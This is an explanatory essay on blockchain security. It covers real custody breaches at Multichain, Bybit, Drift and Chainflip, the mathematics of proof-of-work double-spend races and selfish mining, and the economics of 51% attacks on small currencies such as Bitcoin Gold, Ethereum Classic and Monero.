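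### Multichain's cloud account

Multichain ran a bridge where MPC nodes controlled the coins, and each node was meant to hold only part of the signing power. The Fantom Foundation, a customer, later told the Singapore High Court that the user terms described these nodes as "incapable of one-person control".

On May 21, 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. In a July statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023), the company said its team had contacted the people who were supposed to operate the MPC nodes and learned that their access keys no longer worked. All the node servers were running under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, and nobody else on the team could log in.

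On July 7, more than $127 million left the bridge. Multichain called the transfers abnormal and attributed them to an unknown party. Over the next few days, Zhaojun's sister, who had access to his home computer, moved about $107 million more, according to *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, on the site Web3 Is Going Just Great. The company said she was trying to keep these funds safe. Police then detained her too.

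The transfers of July 7 became public almost at once, but users did not learn who controlled the servers until more than seven weeks after the arrest. The best evidence of who controlled them is Multichain's own damaging admission. The court did not examine the question. Fantom won by default because Multichain never appeared to defend itself, and the judge stressed that the facts in the judgment were mostly Fantom's assertions.

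Multichain's arrangement was thus close to the earlier example of nine parties behind one cloud account. Splitting a key by MPC protects it from someone who takes over one server, but not from the owner of the account that all the servers run on, who may be able to copy their disks, replace their software or switch them off. Multichain lost liveness as well as safety, since the operators could not keep the bridge running or stop the withdrawals.

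### Signers who approved the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a multi-signature wallet that needed three signatures. On February 21, 2025, thieves emptied it of more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. The three signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. The thieves had not stolen the signers' keys or bribed anyone.

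The signers managed the wallet through a website run by its maker, Safe. One signer proposes and signs a transaction there, the others see it listed as pending and add their signatures, and anyone may then submit it to the blockchain. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed how the attackers abused this process in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and used it to add a few lines of code to the website.

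The code activated only for Bybit's wallet. When a Bybit signer approved a transaction, the code saved the real details, substituted a different transaction and sent that one to the signer's device to be signed. It then restored the real details so the next signer would also see a routine transfer on the website.

A wallet of this type stores the address of the program that contains its rules. By signing the substituted transaction, the signers unknowingly made the wallet run the attackers' code. This code replaced the stored address with the address of the attackers' own program, without moving any coins. From then on, the wallet followed that program, which did not require three signatures.

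The signers could have noticed the switch on their signing devices as well as on Safe's website, because the devices received the substituted transaction. Rivas and colleagues think that checking its details carefully could have prevented the theft. But those details are mostly long strings of digits and letters. The most telling difference was a single field that contained 1 instead of 0, and Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction with a 1 in that field a month earlier.

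The forensic firm Sygnia traced the Bybit theft to Safe's cloud storage and found malicious code on every machine used to sign the transaction, The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that the attackers broke into several signers' devices separately. All three signers had loaded the same web page from the same source, and requiring five signatures would have made no difference if the two additional signers had used that page too. They would have had a better chance of noticing the tampering with a second program, from a different supplier, that translated each transaction into plain language. Safe's website had carried the malicious code since at least February 19, according to a timeline by the security company Elastic, so the tampering went unnoticed for about two days.

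A year later, thieves tricked the signers of Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Drift had given broad administrative powers to a five-member "Security Council". The security firm BlockSec concluded that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful transactions in advance, and that these two signatures were enough to take over. Solana transactions normally expire unless they are submitted soon after signing. The attacker used a durable nonce, which keeps signed transactions valid, and so could hold them back for later use.

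On April 1, 2026, the attacker submitted them, took over the council's powers, made Drift accept a worthless token as collateral, and withdrew real assets against it. Fortune (2026) put the loss at $280 million. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) dates the start of preparations on the blockchain to March 23, so anyone watching had nine days to notice them. If the attacker deceived the two signers separately, Drift's real number of independent signers matched the nominal one, and the threshold was too low for what it protected.

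### Stolen shares at Chainflip

Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, had a committee that was in theory much stronger than any of these. Its vaults use threshold signatures. The key was split among 150 validators, 100 of whom had to cooperate to sign, and the network replaced it every three days, according to *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* on Web3 Is Going Just Great. Replacing the key, like renewing the shares as Shamir suggested, stops a thief from collecting shares gradually.

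On November 21, 2026, an attacker took about $12.6 million in bitcoin, ether and dollar-pegged tokens from Chainflip's vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) found that the transactions carried valid signatures from the vaults' keys, although the network had never asked its validators to produce them. The attacker had made the signatures elsewhere, using stolen key shares.

Onchain Diary's *Chainflip* summarizes the company's account of how the attacker got the key shares. The day before the theft, someone registered a new validator with the smallest permitted deposit. This validator never joined the group that held the key, but registration alone allowed it to connect directly to the validators in that group. A flaw in a third-party networking library then let the attacker run code on their machines and copy their shares. Chainflip replaced the key every three days, which was too slow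 to help because the attacker needed only about a day.

Chainflip's 100 signatures gave much less protection than they appeared to, because a thief could write one attack for a flaw that all the validators' machines shared and repeat it on each. Breaking into 100 differently protected machines would have been very hard. Adding more validators with the same software would have added little difficulty.

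| Theft | Signatures required | Separate breaches that were enough | Loss | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 5 of 9 | 1, at Sky Mavis | About $625 million | Theft: 6 days |
| Harmony Horizon, June 2022 | 2 of 5 | 1, at Harmony | About $97 million | Theft: less than a day |
| Multichain, July 2023 | More than one MPC node, under the terms Fantom cited | 1, the chief executive's cloud account | Over $127 million, plus $107 million that his sister moved | Transfers: about a day. Control by one account: over 7 weeks after the arrest |
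| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 | 1, at the wallet's maker | Over $1.4 billion | Tampered website: about 2 days |
| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | At most 2 | About $280 million | Preparations: 9 days |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | 100 of 150 | 1 software flaw, exploited on many machines | About $12.6 million | Hostile validator: about a day |

### Did the mathematics fail?

Engineers often say that thefts like these are operational failures and that the cryptography worked. Two weeks before the Bybit theft, Josselin Feist of the security firm Trail of Bits said of a possible billion-dollar theft in 2025 that "it won't be a smart contract, it'll be an operational security issue". Sky Mavis likewise attributed its loss to social engineering rather than a technical flaw.

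This is correct as a description of what happened. Nobody in the six cases forged a signature without the necessary keys, shares or approvals. The description also helps victims identify what to repair. Sky Mavis needed to revoke old permissions and watch its outflows, rather than adopt a better signature scheme.

The reply that these failures were operational is much weaker as a defense of threshold custody. The theorem assumes that fewer than m signers are compromised, which depends on operational matters such as who stores the keys, who pays for the servers, which website the signers use and who still has permissions from last year. Setting these aside means setting aside the theorem's premise. People split keys because they expect operational failures. If no employee fell for phishing and no server was hacked, one well-kept key would be enough. Ronin's 5-of-9 committee failed after a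 mistake by one employee, which such a committee is supposed to survive.

The nominal threshold is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the protection. To find the actual protection, an auditor can list every company, account, supplier and piece of software involved, note which signatures an attacker could obtain by controlling each one, and look for the smallest combination that yields m signatures. This would have exposed the weakness at Ronin and Multichain to anyone who knew about the permission and the cloud account. The list would also have had to include the wallet's website at Bybit and the networking library at Chainflip, which are easier to overlook because neither is a signer.

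These six cases don't show how often threshold custody fails, since committees that fended off a thief rarely make the news. The cases also don't show that a single point of control would be safer. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance after compromising the computers of three software engineers (AsiaOne, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack*, 2026). Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, points out that nobody stole Binance's keys. The exchange's own systems signed whatever the attackers wrote, because wallets that pay out around the clock work without human approval. Three signers who each checked large transfers by independent means might well have stopped that theft, but they would also have slowed every withdrawal they had to check.

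## How proof of work relies on a majority of computing power

Anyone with enough computing power can attack Bitcoin without having anyone's key, whereas a thief who targets a custody committee has to get access to particular people, accounts or machines.

### Mining and the most-work rule

Each miner gathers valid transactions into a candidate block, which counts only if its hash is below a target number. Miners can't predict hashes, so they keep changing a counter in the block, called a nonce, until a hash succeeds. If the hash has to begin with 20 zero bits, a miner needs about a million attempts on average, but anyone can check the result by computing a single hash. Failed attempts bring a miner no closer to success, so the chance of finding the next block is the miner's share of the hashrate.

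The successful miner sends the block to the other miners, who check that its transactions are valid and that nobody has already spent the coins, and then start working on the next block. The successful miner earns newly created coins and the transaction fees if the block stays in the chain. Every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the target so that blocks keep appearing about every ten minutes, however many machines are mining.

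In Nakamoto's description, miners accept a block by trying to extend it, without casting a separate vote. If there are competing branches, they extend the one that would take the most work to produce on average. People often call this the longest-chain rule, and the longest branch does represent the most work when all blocks are equally hard to find. But six blocks of difficulty 2 represent more work than ten blocks of difficulty 1, so miners would follow the shorter branch. If they only counted blocks, an attacker who lowered the difficulty on a private branch could build a longer branch out of easy blocks, and miners would switch to it.

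When two branches represent equal work, Bitcoin miners stay with the one they saw first. *The Power of Random Symmetry-Breaking in Nakamoto Consensus* (Su, Liu and Narula, 2021) calls this the "first-seen" rule. The next block usually breaks the tie. Accidental forks are rare because blocks spread within seconds. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) gives a rate of about one per 60 blocks.

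Each attempt to mine a block can extend only one branch, so the branch that most of the hashrate works on grows fastest in the long run. However, no branch is ever final, because one with more work can always appear later. The recipient of a payment can only estimate how likely that is.

### The catch-up race

Suppose a buyer pays for a car and secretly starts mining a rival branch to double-spend the coins. The seller hands over the keys only after the honest miners have added z blocks.

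Suppose the attacker has a share q of the hashrate and the honest miners have the rest, p = 1 − q. Let r be the probability that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of one block. With probability q, the attacker finds the next block and catches up. With probability p, the honest miners find it, leaving the attacker two blocks behind. The attacker must then make up one block twice, which has probability r². This gives r = q + pr², which has the solutions 1 and q/p. If q is smaller than p, the honest branch tends to pull away, so catching up isn't certain and r must be q/p.

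An attacker who is z blocks behind has to make up one block z times, so the probability of catching up is (q/p)^z, where q is the attacker's share of the hashrate and p is the honest miners' share. With 30% of the hashrate, an attacker catches up from one block behind 43% of the time, from six blocks behind 0.6% of the time, and from ten blocks behind 0.02% of the time.

The seller doesn't know how many blocks the attacker has already found in secret. Suppose the attacker has 10% of the hashrate and the seller waits for two blocks. When the honest miners find the second block, the attacker has found none with probability 81%, one with probability 16.2%, and two or more with probability 2.8%. The attacker's chance of catching up is 1/81 in the first case, 1/9 in the second and 1 in the third, so the overall chance is 5.6%. This is an overestimate because it counts matching the honest branch's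 length as success, while miners stay with the branch they saw first.

Nakamoto's figure for this example, 5.1%, is slightly too low because Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. Sometimes they take longer, which gives the attacker more time. *Double spend races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) corrected the calculation and proved that the risk falls exponentially with the number of blocks, as Nakamoto had said. The table shows how many blocks a seller must wait for to reduce the risk below 0.1%.

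| Attacker's share of hashrate | Nakamoto's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 |
| 15% | 8 | 9 |
| 20% | 11 | 13 |
| 25% | 15 | 20 |
| 30% | 24 | 32 |
| 35% | 41 | 58 |
| 40% | 89 | 133 |
| 45% | 340 | 539 |

A seller can also use the time taken to find the blocks to estimate the risk of a double spend. While an attacker with 10% of the hashrate mines in secret, the honest miners need 67 minutes on average to find six blocks. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's formula gives a risk of 0.02% if they take exactly that long and 0.42% if they take twice as long.

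The table also shows that an honest majority does little to protect a seller who doesn't wait for enough blocks. Against an attacker with 45% of the computing power, the risk after six blocks is still 73%. Waiting for 539 blocks would take almost a week, because the honest miners would find a block only every 18 minutes.

At 50%, q/p equals 1, and so does every power of it, so the attacker is certain to catch up eventually, however far behind it is, although the average time this takes is infinite. Above 50%, the attacker gains an average of q − p blocks per block found by anyone. An attacker with 55% needs about 60 blocks, or ten hours, to make up a deficit of six blocks, and about a week to make up 100. Waiting longer makes the attack slower and more expensive, but a seller can't prevent it this way if the attacker keeps the majority.

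### What a majority can and cannot do

A miner with a majority of the computing power can reverse its own payments, leave out other people's transactions and choose the order of those it includes. *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* (2026) proves that an attacker with more hashrate than the honest miners can fill the entire accepted chain with its own blocks, by mining in private and publishing whenever it is ahead. The attacker then collects all the mining rewards.

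An attacker with a majority of the computing power still can't spend coins that belong to someone else, because it can't forge the owner's signature. It also can't award itself a million extra coins, because users whose software checks every block will reject a block that breaks the rules. These users apply the most-work rule only to valid branches, so they stay on a valid branch even if an invalid one has ten times as much work.

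Courtois (2014) wrote in *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* that a majority of miners could change Bitcoin's fixed money supply. The change would apply only to users who install software that accepts it. Everyone else would reject the new blocks, but with few honest miners left, their branch would grow slowly and be easy to attack.

This protection works only for users who check the transactions themselves. Nakamoto also proposed a lighter method for users who don't want to process the whole ledger. They download only the headers, which are short summaries of the blocks, and confirm that a payment appears in the branch with the most work. An attacker with a majority of the computing power can fool these users with invented transactions for as long as it keeps outpacing the honest miners. Nakamoto therefore expected that businesses that receive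 frequent payments would want to check everything themselves.

Some miners skip the checks too, at least at first. Checking a block takes time and earns nothing, so they start extending it as soon as it arrives. In July 2015, miners who did this built on an invalid block and caused temporary forks in Bitcoin. An attacker can exploit this habit by deliberately publishing invalid blocks, each of which may waste the work honest miners put into several blocks on top of it.

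Zhou, Xiao and Qin studied the worst case, in which all honest miners mine on new blocks before checking them, in *Security Limits of Mining Before Validation in Nakamoto Consensus* (2026). They proved that an attacker can eventually remove any block if the attacker finds, on average, more than one block in the time that checking may take. An attacker with half of Bitcoin's hashrate finds a block every 20 minutes on average, so a minority attacker could succeed this way only if checking could take longer than that. The danger is greater on chains with faster blocks.

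### A proof against every strategy

Nakamoto analyzed only one attack, the secret branch. An attacker might do better by sending different blocks to different miners so that they split their hashrate between branches. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; first version 2015) gave the first formal proof that covers any strategy. Its model has n miners with equal hashrate, of which an adversary controls t, and divides time into rounds long enough for a message to reach everyone.

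A formal analysis of proof of work proved three properties. *Common prefix* means that if an honest miner removes the last k blocks from its chain, every other honest miner's chain begins with what is left, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as k grows. *Chain growth* means that the honest miners' chains grow at some minimum rate. *Chain quality* means that the adversary contributes at most a fraction t/(n−t) of the blocks in any long stretch. Common prefix gives the ledger safety. The other two give it liveness, because some honest blocks always get in, and they can include transactions that the adversary left out.

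The proof of common prefix relies on rounds in which exactly one honest miner finds a block. The other honest miners receive this block before the next round, so they never produce a competing block at the same height. If two honest miners have different blocks at that height, at least one of the blocks must come from the adversary. To keep honest miners divided for long, the adversary therefore has to find at least one block for every such round, which it can't do if its hashrate is low enough.

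The proof needs more than a bare honest majority because rounds in which several honest miners find blocks don't help the argument. It assumes that t ≤ (1 − δ)(n − t), where t is the adversary's hashrate, n is the total, and δ is greater than 3f + 3ε. The term f is the probability that honest miners find at least one block in a round, and ε allows for random variation. Garay and colleagues estimate that f is about 2% to 3% for Bitcoin, assuming that messages take up to 20 seconds to reach everyone. If f is 3%, the adversary must have less than 91% of the honest miners' hashrate, or about 47.6% of the total, and the limit is slightly lower once ε is included.

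The paper acknowledges that its proof assumes a fixed number of miners and doesn't show that miners have any reason to follow the protocol.

### Why slow messages help the attacker

Part of the gap between 47.6% and 50% is due to the method of proof, and part is due to work that honest miners lose to network delay. While a new block is traveling through the network, some honest miners are still trying to extend the previous one. If they succeed, they create a second block at the same height, which doesn't make the honest branch any longer. An attacker that coordinates its machines closely doesn't lose work in this way.

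Suppose the honest miners find a block every T seconds on average and a message takes up to Δ seconds. In the worst case, the honest branch gains one block every T + Δ seconds, because each new block must first reach everyone before the next one is sure to build on it. An attacker wins the race if it finds blocks faster than that. If β is the attacker's share and λ is the rate at which all miners together find blocks, the network is secure when

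β < (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ).

*Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins* (Dembo, Tse and colleagues, 2020) proved that this is the exact threshold when there are many small honest miners. If an attacker has too little hashrate to win the race with a secret branch in the long run, no other strategy will work either. The proof treats any attack as many simultaneous races between separate attacker branches and a single sequence of honest blocks. Below the threshold, there are always some honest blocks that no earlier attacker branch will ever overtake. Everything up to such a block is permanent, although nobody can tell which blocks these are. *Rigorous and Generalized Proof of Security of Bitcoin Protocol* later repaired a step in this kind of proof, because earlier work had wrongly treated a process as a random walk.

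The formula gives the following thresholds for a delay of 20 seconds.

| Average time between blocks | Largest tolerable share of hashrate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 49.6% |
| 1 minute | 45.9% |
| 20 seconds | 38.2% |
| 2 seconds | 9.0% |

Because Bitcoin produces blocks slowly, an attacker needs close to half of the hashrate. A currency with the same rules but a block every two seconds would be at risk from an attacker with a tenth of the hashrate.

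Su and colleagues point out that the formal honest-majority assumption already requires blocks to be rare. They also found that blocks don't need to be rare if nobody attacks. Even if every miner finds a block in every round, the miners' shared history keeps growing as long as they choose at random between branches of equal length.

### Selfish mining

The proofs assume that most miners follow the rules, and Nakamoto relied on self-interest to make them do so. Eyal and Sirer showed that a pool with less than half of the hashrate can sometimes earn more by breaking the rules. In their strategy, *selfish mining*, the pool keeps new blocks secret so that other miners waste effort on blocks that will end up outside the chain.

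Let α be the pool's share of the hashrate. The pool's decisions depend on how many blocks its secret branch is ahead.

- **Lead 0:** Everyone works on the same branch. If the pool finds a block, it keeps it secret and has a lead of 1. If someone else finds one, the pool accepts it and the lead stays at 0.
- **Lead 1:** If the pool finds another block, its lead grows to 2. If the others find one, the pool immediately publishes its own, which creates a tie. Eyal and Sirer call this state 0′.
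- **Tie (0′):** The pool continues on its own block. A fraction γ of the honest miners also build on it, because it reached them first, and the rest build on the rival block. If the pool finds the next block, it earns two rewards. If an honest miner extends the pool's block, each side earns one, and if an honest miner extends the rival block, the pool earns nothing. The lead then returns to 0.
- **Lead 2:** If the pool finds a block, the lead grows to 3. If the others find one, the pool publishes its whole branch, which is one block longer than theirs. It earns both rewards, the honest block drops out, and the lead returns to 0.
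- **Lead 3 or more:** Whenever the others find a block, the pool publishes one of its own and its lead shrinks by 1. The honest block will eventually drop out.

Eyal and Sirer calculated how often the system is in each state and added up the rewards. The pool's share of the blocks in the final chain is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

They checked this formula by simulating 1,000 miners, and the results matched.

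For example, suppose a pool has 40% of the hashrate and loses every tie in which an honest miner finds the next block, so γ = 0. Out of every 100 blocks, the pool finds 40 and the other miners find 60. Selfish mining wastes about 6 of the pool's blocks and 24 of the others'. The pool therefore has about 34 of the remaining 70 blocks and earns 48% of the rewards.

The pool initially loses money, because it earns 34 rewards in the time it would have earned 40. It profits only after the software responds to the chain's overly slow growth by making blocks easier to find. In this example, that adjustment would take up to about three weeks in Bitcoin.

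Selfish mining becomes profitable at the size where R equals α, which is (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). This threshold is one third if γ = 0, one quarter if γ = 1/2, and zero if γ = 1.

| Pool's share of hashrate | Share of rewards, γ = 0 | Share of rewards, γ = 1/2 | Share of rewards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

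Eyal and Sirer thought that a pool could push γ close to 1 by connecting many fake participants to the network, which would watch for honest blocks and spread the pool's block ahead of them. As a remedy, they proposed that miners choose at random between tied branches, which would fix γ at 1/2 and the threshold at one quarter. Even so, a pool with more than a third of the hashrate profits whatever the value of γ. In practice, γ may be much lower than they feared. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) estimated that it was close to zero on that network.

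Eyal and Sirer also predicted that a selfish mining pool above the threshold would grow until it had a majority. Each member's income rises with the size of the pool, so other miners have a reason to join and members have a reason to let them in. The prediction assumes that miners care only about their share of the rewards. Many also own expensive machines and coins, which would lose value if users lost confidence in the currency. Even if the pool hides its identity, the wasted blocks are visible. In the example, they make up almost a third of all blocks, compared with a normal rate below 2%.

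Selfish mining is consistent with the Backbone proof. Under that proof, the selfish pool is corrupt and the other 60% of the computing power is honest, so the ledger remains safe for anyone who waits long enough. The chain quality bound allows a worse outcome, in which a pool with 40% of the computing power contributes up to two thirds of the blocks. Garay and colleagues describe a strategy that reaches this limit if the pool wins every tie. But the honest majority in the example earns only 52% of the rewards for 60% of the work. An honest majority can keep the ledger safe even when honesty isn't the best strategy, but if enough miners respond to the incentive, honest miners will no longer be a majority.

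Some results on incentives are more favorable. Garay and colleagues cite work by Badertscher and others, who found that if miners earn a reward for each block they add and pay for their mining, the protocol works as intended even without the assumption that most miners are honest. This is reassuring only if real miners have such simple motives, and an attacker who profits from a double spend does not.

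### Majorities that last an hour

Double-spending attackers need their hashrate only during the race. Suppose someone brings in machines with 1.5 times the hashrate of all the honest miners, which gives them 60% of the new total. In the hour that the honest miners take to find six blocks, the attacker finds nine on average. Nobody else sees these blocks until the attacker publishes them, and the public chain grows at its usual speed until then. If the attacker instead diverts machines that were already mining, the public chain grows more slowly, but this can also happen by chance.

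Courtois called the usual notion of a 51% attack "highly misleading" and focused on how quickly hashrate can change. Bitcoin's hashrate increased about a thousandfold in the year to April 2014, so a miner who started with 60% and bought no new machines would have ended with about 0.06%. Courtois also noted that many smaller currencies cut their mining rewards abruptly, which drives miners away and makes double spending easier. If two thirds of a currency's hashrate leaves after such a cut, a remaining miner who had 20% now has 60% without buying any machines.

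Lee and Kim showed mathematically that a pool whose average share of computing power is below the threshold for profitable selfish mining can still profit if it withholds blocks only when its share is temporarily high. A pool whose monthly average looks safe may therefore still be able to double spend or profit from selfish mining.

The number of miners is also a poor guide to how widely control is shared, because of pools. Courtois estimated that Bitcoin had some 100,000 miners in 2014, most of whom worked through large pools, but fewer than 8,000 computers that kept and checked the full ledger.

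## 51% attacks that happened

The usual victim of a majority attack is a cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges accept large deposits from strangers, let them trade as soon as the deposit is credited, and pay out in other currencies. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues, 2020) outlines the attack, and the example below adds numbers.

### From deposit to reorg

Suppose a small currency produces a block every ten minutes, and an exchange credits deposits after 20 blocks. An attacker owns 10,000 coins worth $10 each and has rented machines with 1.5 times the honest miners' combined hashrate. The latest block is number 1,000.

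1. The attacker signs two transactions that spend the same 10,000 coins. One pays the exchange and the other pays an address of the attacker's own. The attacker announces only the first.
2. The honest miners put the deposit into block 1,001. The attacker mines a different block 1,001, which contains the other transaction, and keeps it secret.
3. After 200 minutes, the honest miners have added 20 blocks, and the exchange credits the deposit. The secret branch is about 30 blocks long.
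4. The attacker sells the coins for bitcoin and withdraws it, which takes another 20 minutes. The public branch is now 22 blocks long and the secret one about 33.
5. The attacker publishes the secret branch. Everyone's software switches to it because it contains more work, and the 22 public blocks drop out. Miners can't put the deposit into a later block, because the coins have already been spent in the new history.

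The exchange has paid out $100,000 in bitcoin and received nothing. The reorg affects only the small currency, so it doesn't return the bitcoin. Customers who bought the attacker's coins still have them in their exchange accounts, so the exchange has to cover the loss. Most other payments in the 22 lost blocks go back into the queue and enter the chain later. The honest miners lose 22 block rewards. The attacker has the 10,000 coins back and collects 33 rewards.

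An attacker who fails also loses little. If the exchange becomes suspicious and freezes the withdrawal, the attacker can still publish the secret branch, recover the deposit and keep the block rewards.

### Rented hashrate and small currencies

The attacker in the example can rent hashrate instead of owning machines. On NiceHash, owners of mining machines sell their hashrate for a limited time, and the buyer decides what the machines mine. The website Crypto51 lists what it would cost to rent a network's entire hashrate for an hour and how much of it is available on NiceHash. Moroz and colleagues call Crypto51 well known but sometimes unreliable.

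Renting machines works best against a small currency that uses the same puzzle as a large one. Suppose the large currency has 100 times the hashrate of the small one. Someone who rents 1.5% of the large currency's machines and moves them to the small one then has 60% of its new total hashrate. The large currency's users would hardly notice their absence, and the machines' owners only have to accept the best offer. When the rental ends, the machines go back to the large currency.

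The best-known victims, Bitcoin Gold and Ethereum Classic, were exposed in roughly this way. Bitcoin Gold was designed for mining on graphics cards, which can also mine many other currencies. In May 2018, attackers double-spent about $18 million worth of it, and further attacks followed in January 2020. Ethereum Classic used the same mining puzzle as the much larger Ethereum. Attackers double-spent 219,500 of its coins in January 2019. Three more attacks followed in August 2020, the first of which reversed thousands of blocks.

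Measuring reorgs in blocks rather than time exaggerates the difference between such reorgs and those on slower chains. Ethereum Classic produced a block roughly every 13 seconds, so a thousand blocks took less than four hours. Six blocks took little more than a minute, compared with an hour on Bitcoin. The Digital Currency Initiative, a research group at MIT, recorded about 40 reorgs of six or more blocks across various currencies in 2019 and 2020, but six blocks took different lengths of time on different chains.

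Nobody has a complete list of these attacks. Software that joins a network after a reorg normally downloads only the winning branch, so researchers need to be watching when the reorg happens. *An empirical analysis of chain reorganizations and double-spend attacks on proof-of-work cryptocurrencies* (Lovejoy, 2020) describes a system that watches many currencies at once. The recorded branches may show that someone spent the same coins twice, but not whether the first recipient was an exchange that lost money or another account of the attacker's.

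Observers can also disagree about the size of a reorg. In August 2021, someone attacked Bitcoin SV, a small offshoot of Bitcoin that uses the same puzzle. The security expert Kim Nilsson told CoinDesk (2021) that the first reorg was about 100 blocks deep. The lead developer of the analytics platform Blockchair agreed and said it had wiped out 570,000 transactions. Coin Metrics, another analytics firm, detected a reorg of 14 blocks with its monitoring tool. Branches were replacing one another so quickly that Nilsson had lost track of them by the next day.

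### What an attack costs

Moroz and his co-authors calculated the cost of an attack with rented machines. Let p be the block reward in dollars. If miners can come and go freely, together they spend about p on each block. If they spent less, mining would be profitable and more miners would join, and if they spent more, some would leave.

Suppose the attacker has to mine e blocks, and renting on short notice costs a fraction κ more than the usual price. The attacker pays (1 + κ)ep. It doesn't matter how many machines this involves, because twice as many machines cost twice as much per hour but finish in half the time. The attacker also earns e block rewards. If news of the attack reduces the currency's price by a fraction Δ, these are worth (1 − Δ)ep. The net cost of the attack is the difference:

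(1 + κ)ep − (1 − Δ)ep = (κ + Δ)ep.

The next table applies this formula to a currency with a block reward of $1,000.

| Extra rental cost (κ) | Fall in the currency's price (Δ) | Net cost, 6 blocks | Net cost, 100 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | 0% | $1,200 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 10% | $1,800 | $30,000 |
| 20% | 50% | $4,200 | $70,000 |

In the first row, the rewards pay for the whole attack, so reversing a payment of any size is profitable, however long the recipient waits. Moroz and colleagues think this case is probably unrealistic. At the other extreme, an attack is impossible if the market doesn't have enough hashrate for sale.

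Under the conditions in the third row, an exchange that waits for 100 blocks is safe only if an attacker can steal less than $30,000 in total with one reorg, including from other exchanges.

### Budish's argument

The calculation builds on *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018), which combines two conditions. Competition drives miners' spending up to the value of the rewards, and an attack must cost more than it brings in to be deterred. The attacker has to outspend the honest miners only while the attack lasts, so the cost is some multiple of the reward for one block. The network must therefore pay miners a large amount for every block to deter a theft that might happen once.

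Suppose that in the formula above, κ and Δ add up to 30% and exchanges wait for 100 blocks. To make a theft of $1 million unprofitable, the reward must exceed $1,000,000 / (0.3 × 100), or about $33,000 per block. With a block every ten minutes, that comes to $1.75 billion a year. Deterring a theft of $2 million would cost twice as much.

If blockchains became an important part of the financial system, their security costs would have to grow with the sums an attacker could steal. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2025) contrasts this with trust that rests on law, reputation and collateral, which becomes cheaper per dollar as the amounts grow. A legal system that can find and punish thieves doesn't have to double its budget when the payments it protects double in size.

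Bitcoin has moved very large payments for years without a known double spend of this kind, so the simple argument must be missing something. In 2019, Budish named specialized hardware as one explanation. Bitcoin's miners use chips that are useless for anything except its puzzle, so an attacker who has to buy them risks more than the running costs. Suppose the necessary machines cost $5 billion, and an attack would damage confidence in Bitcoin so badly that the machines lost 40% of their value. The attacker would lose $2 billion, even if the block rewards covered all the electricity. Owners who rent out their machines face the same risk. Hasu and others argued in a 2019 white paper, discussed by Moroz and his co-authors, that this gives miners a reason not to rent to attackers.

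This is a good reply for Bitcoin, but it makes security depend on an attack being disastrous for the currency. Budish describes the choice as "pick your poison": if the price hardly moves, the attacker's machines keep their value, so the attacker has no loss to fear from them, and if it collapses, everyone who holds the currency loses money along with the attacker.

Small currencies get little of this protection even if their miners use specialized machines. The chips that mine Bitcoin SV also mine Bitcoin, so they would remain valuable if Bitcoin SV became worthless. The protection requires that the machines' value depend on the currency under attack, and for most of the known victims it did not.

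Moroz and his co-authors compiled the known double spends up to February 2020 and found them on currencies with little mining power, such as Bitcoin Gold, but not on Bitcoin. Bitcoin has both much larger rewards than Bitcoin Gold and mining machines with no other use, so the comparison can't show which of the two has protected it.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Writers use the term "51% attack" loosely. *Rent to Pwn the Blockchain* (Seifried, 2020) applies it to any attack that gains enough votes to hijack a network, including some that need only 34%. Some reports called Litecoin's 2026 reorg a 51% attack, although a software fault caused it. Monero's attacker applied the label to its own attack.

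Monero is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Its mining puzzle is designed for ordinary computer processors, so that special chips give little advantage. In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic directed its miners to Monero and announced a "51% takeover". Qubic said it sold the Monero it earned to pay bonuses to the miners and buy back its own token, QUBIC.

DL News' *Monero hashrate tug-of-war eases as Qubic loses 51% dominance* reported that Qubic had briefly held 51% of the hashrate and that the exchange Kraken had frozen Monero deposits as a precaution but left trading and withdrawals open. In April 2026, Monero.how's *Monero Weekly Roundup* (2026) reported that Qubic was gradually leaving Monero, and still described the project as having controlled more than half of the hashrate.

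Lee and Kim checked the claim by working out which blocks were Qubic's, which is difficult because Monero pays each block reward to a one-time address that outsiders can't connect to the miner. They started with blocks they could attribute to Qubic that had lost out in forks, and noticed typical patterns in a field that miners fill with arbitrary data. They then found 13,000 blocks with these patterns. Two members of the Monero community had independently compiled a list of 13,771 blocks by monitoring traffic on Qubic's network, and it included 12,989 of the 13,000.

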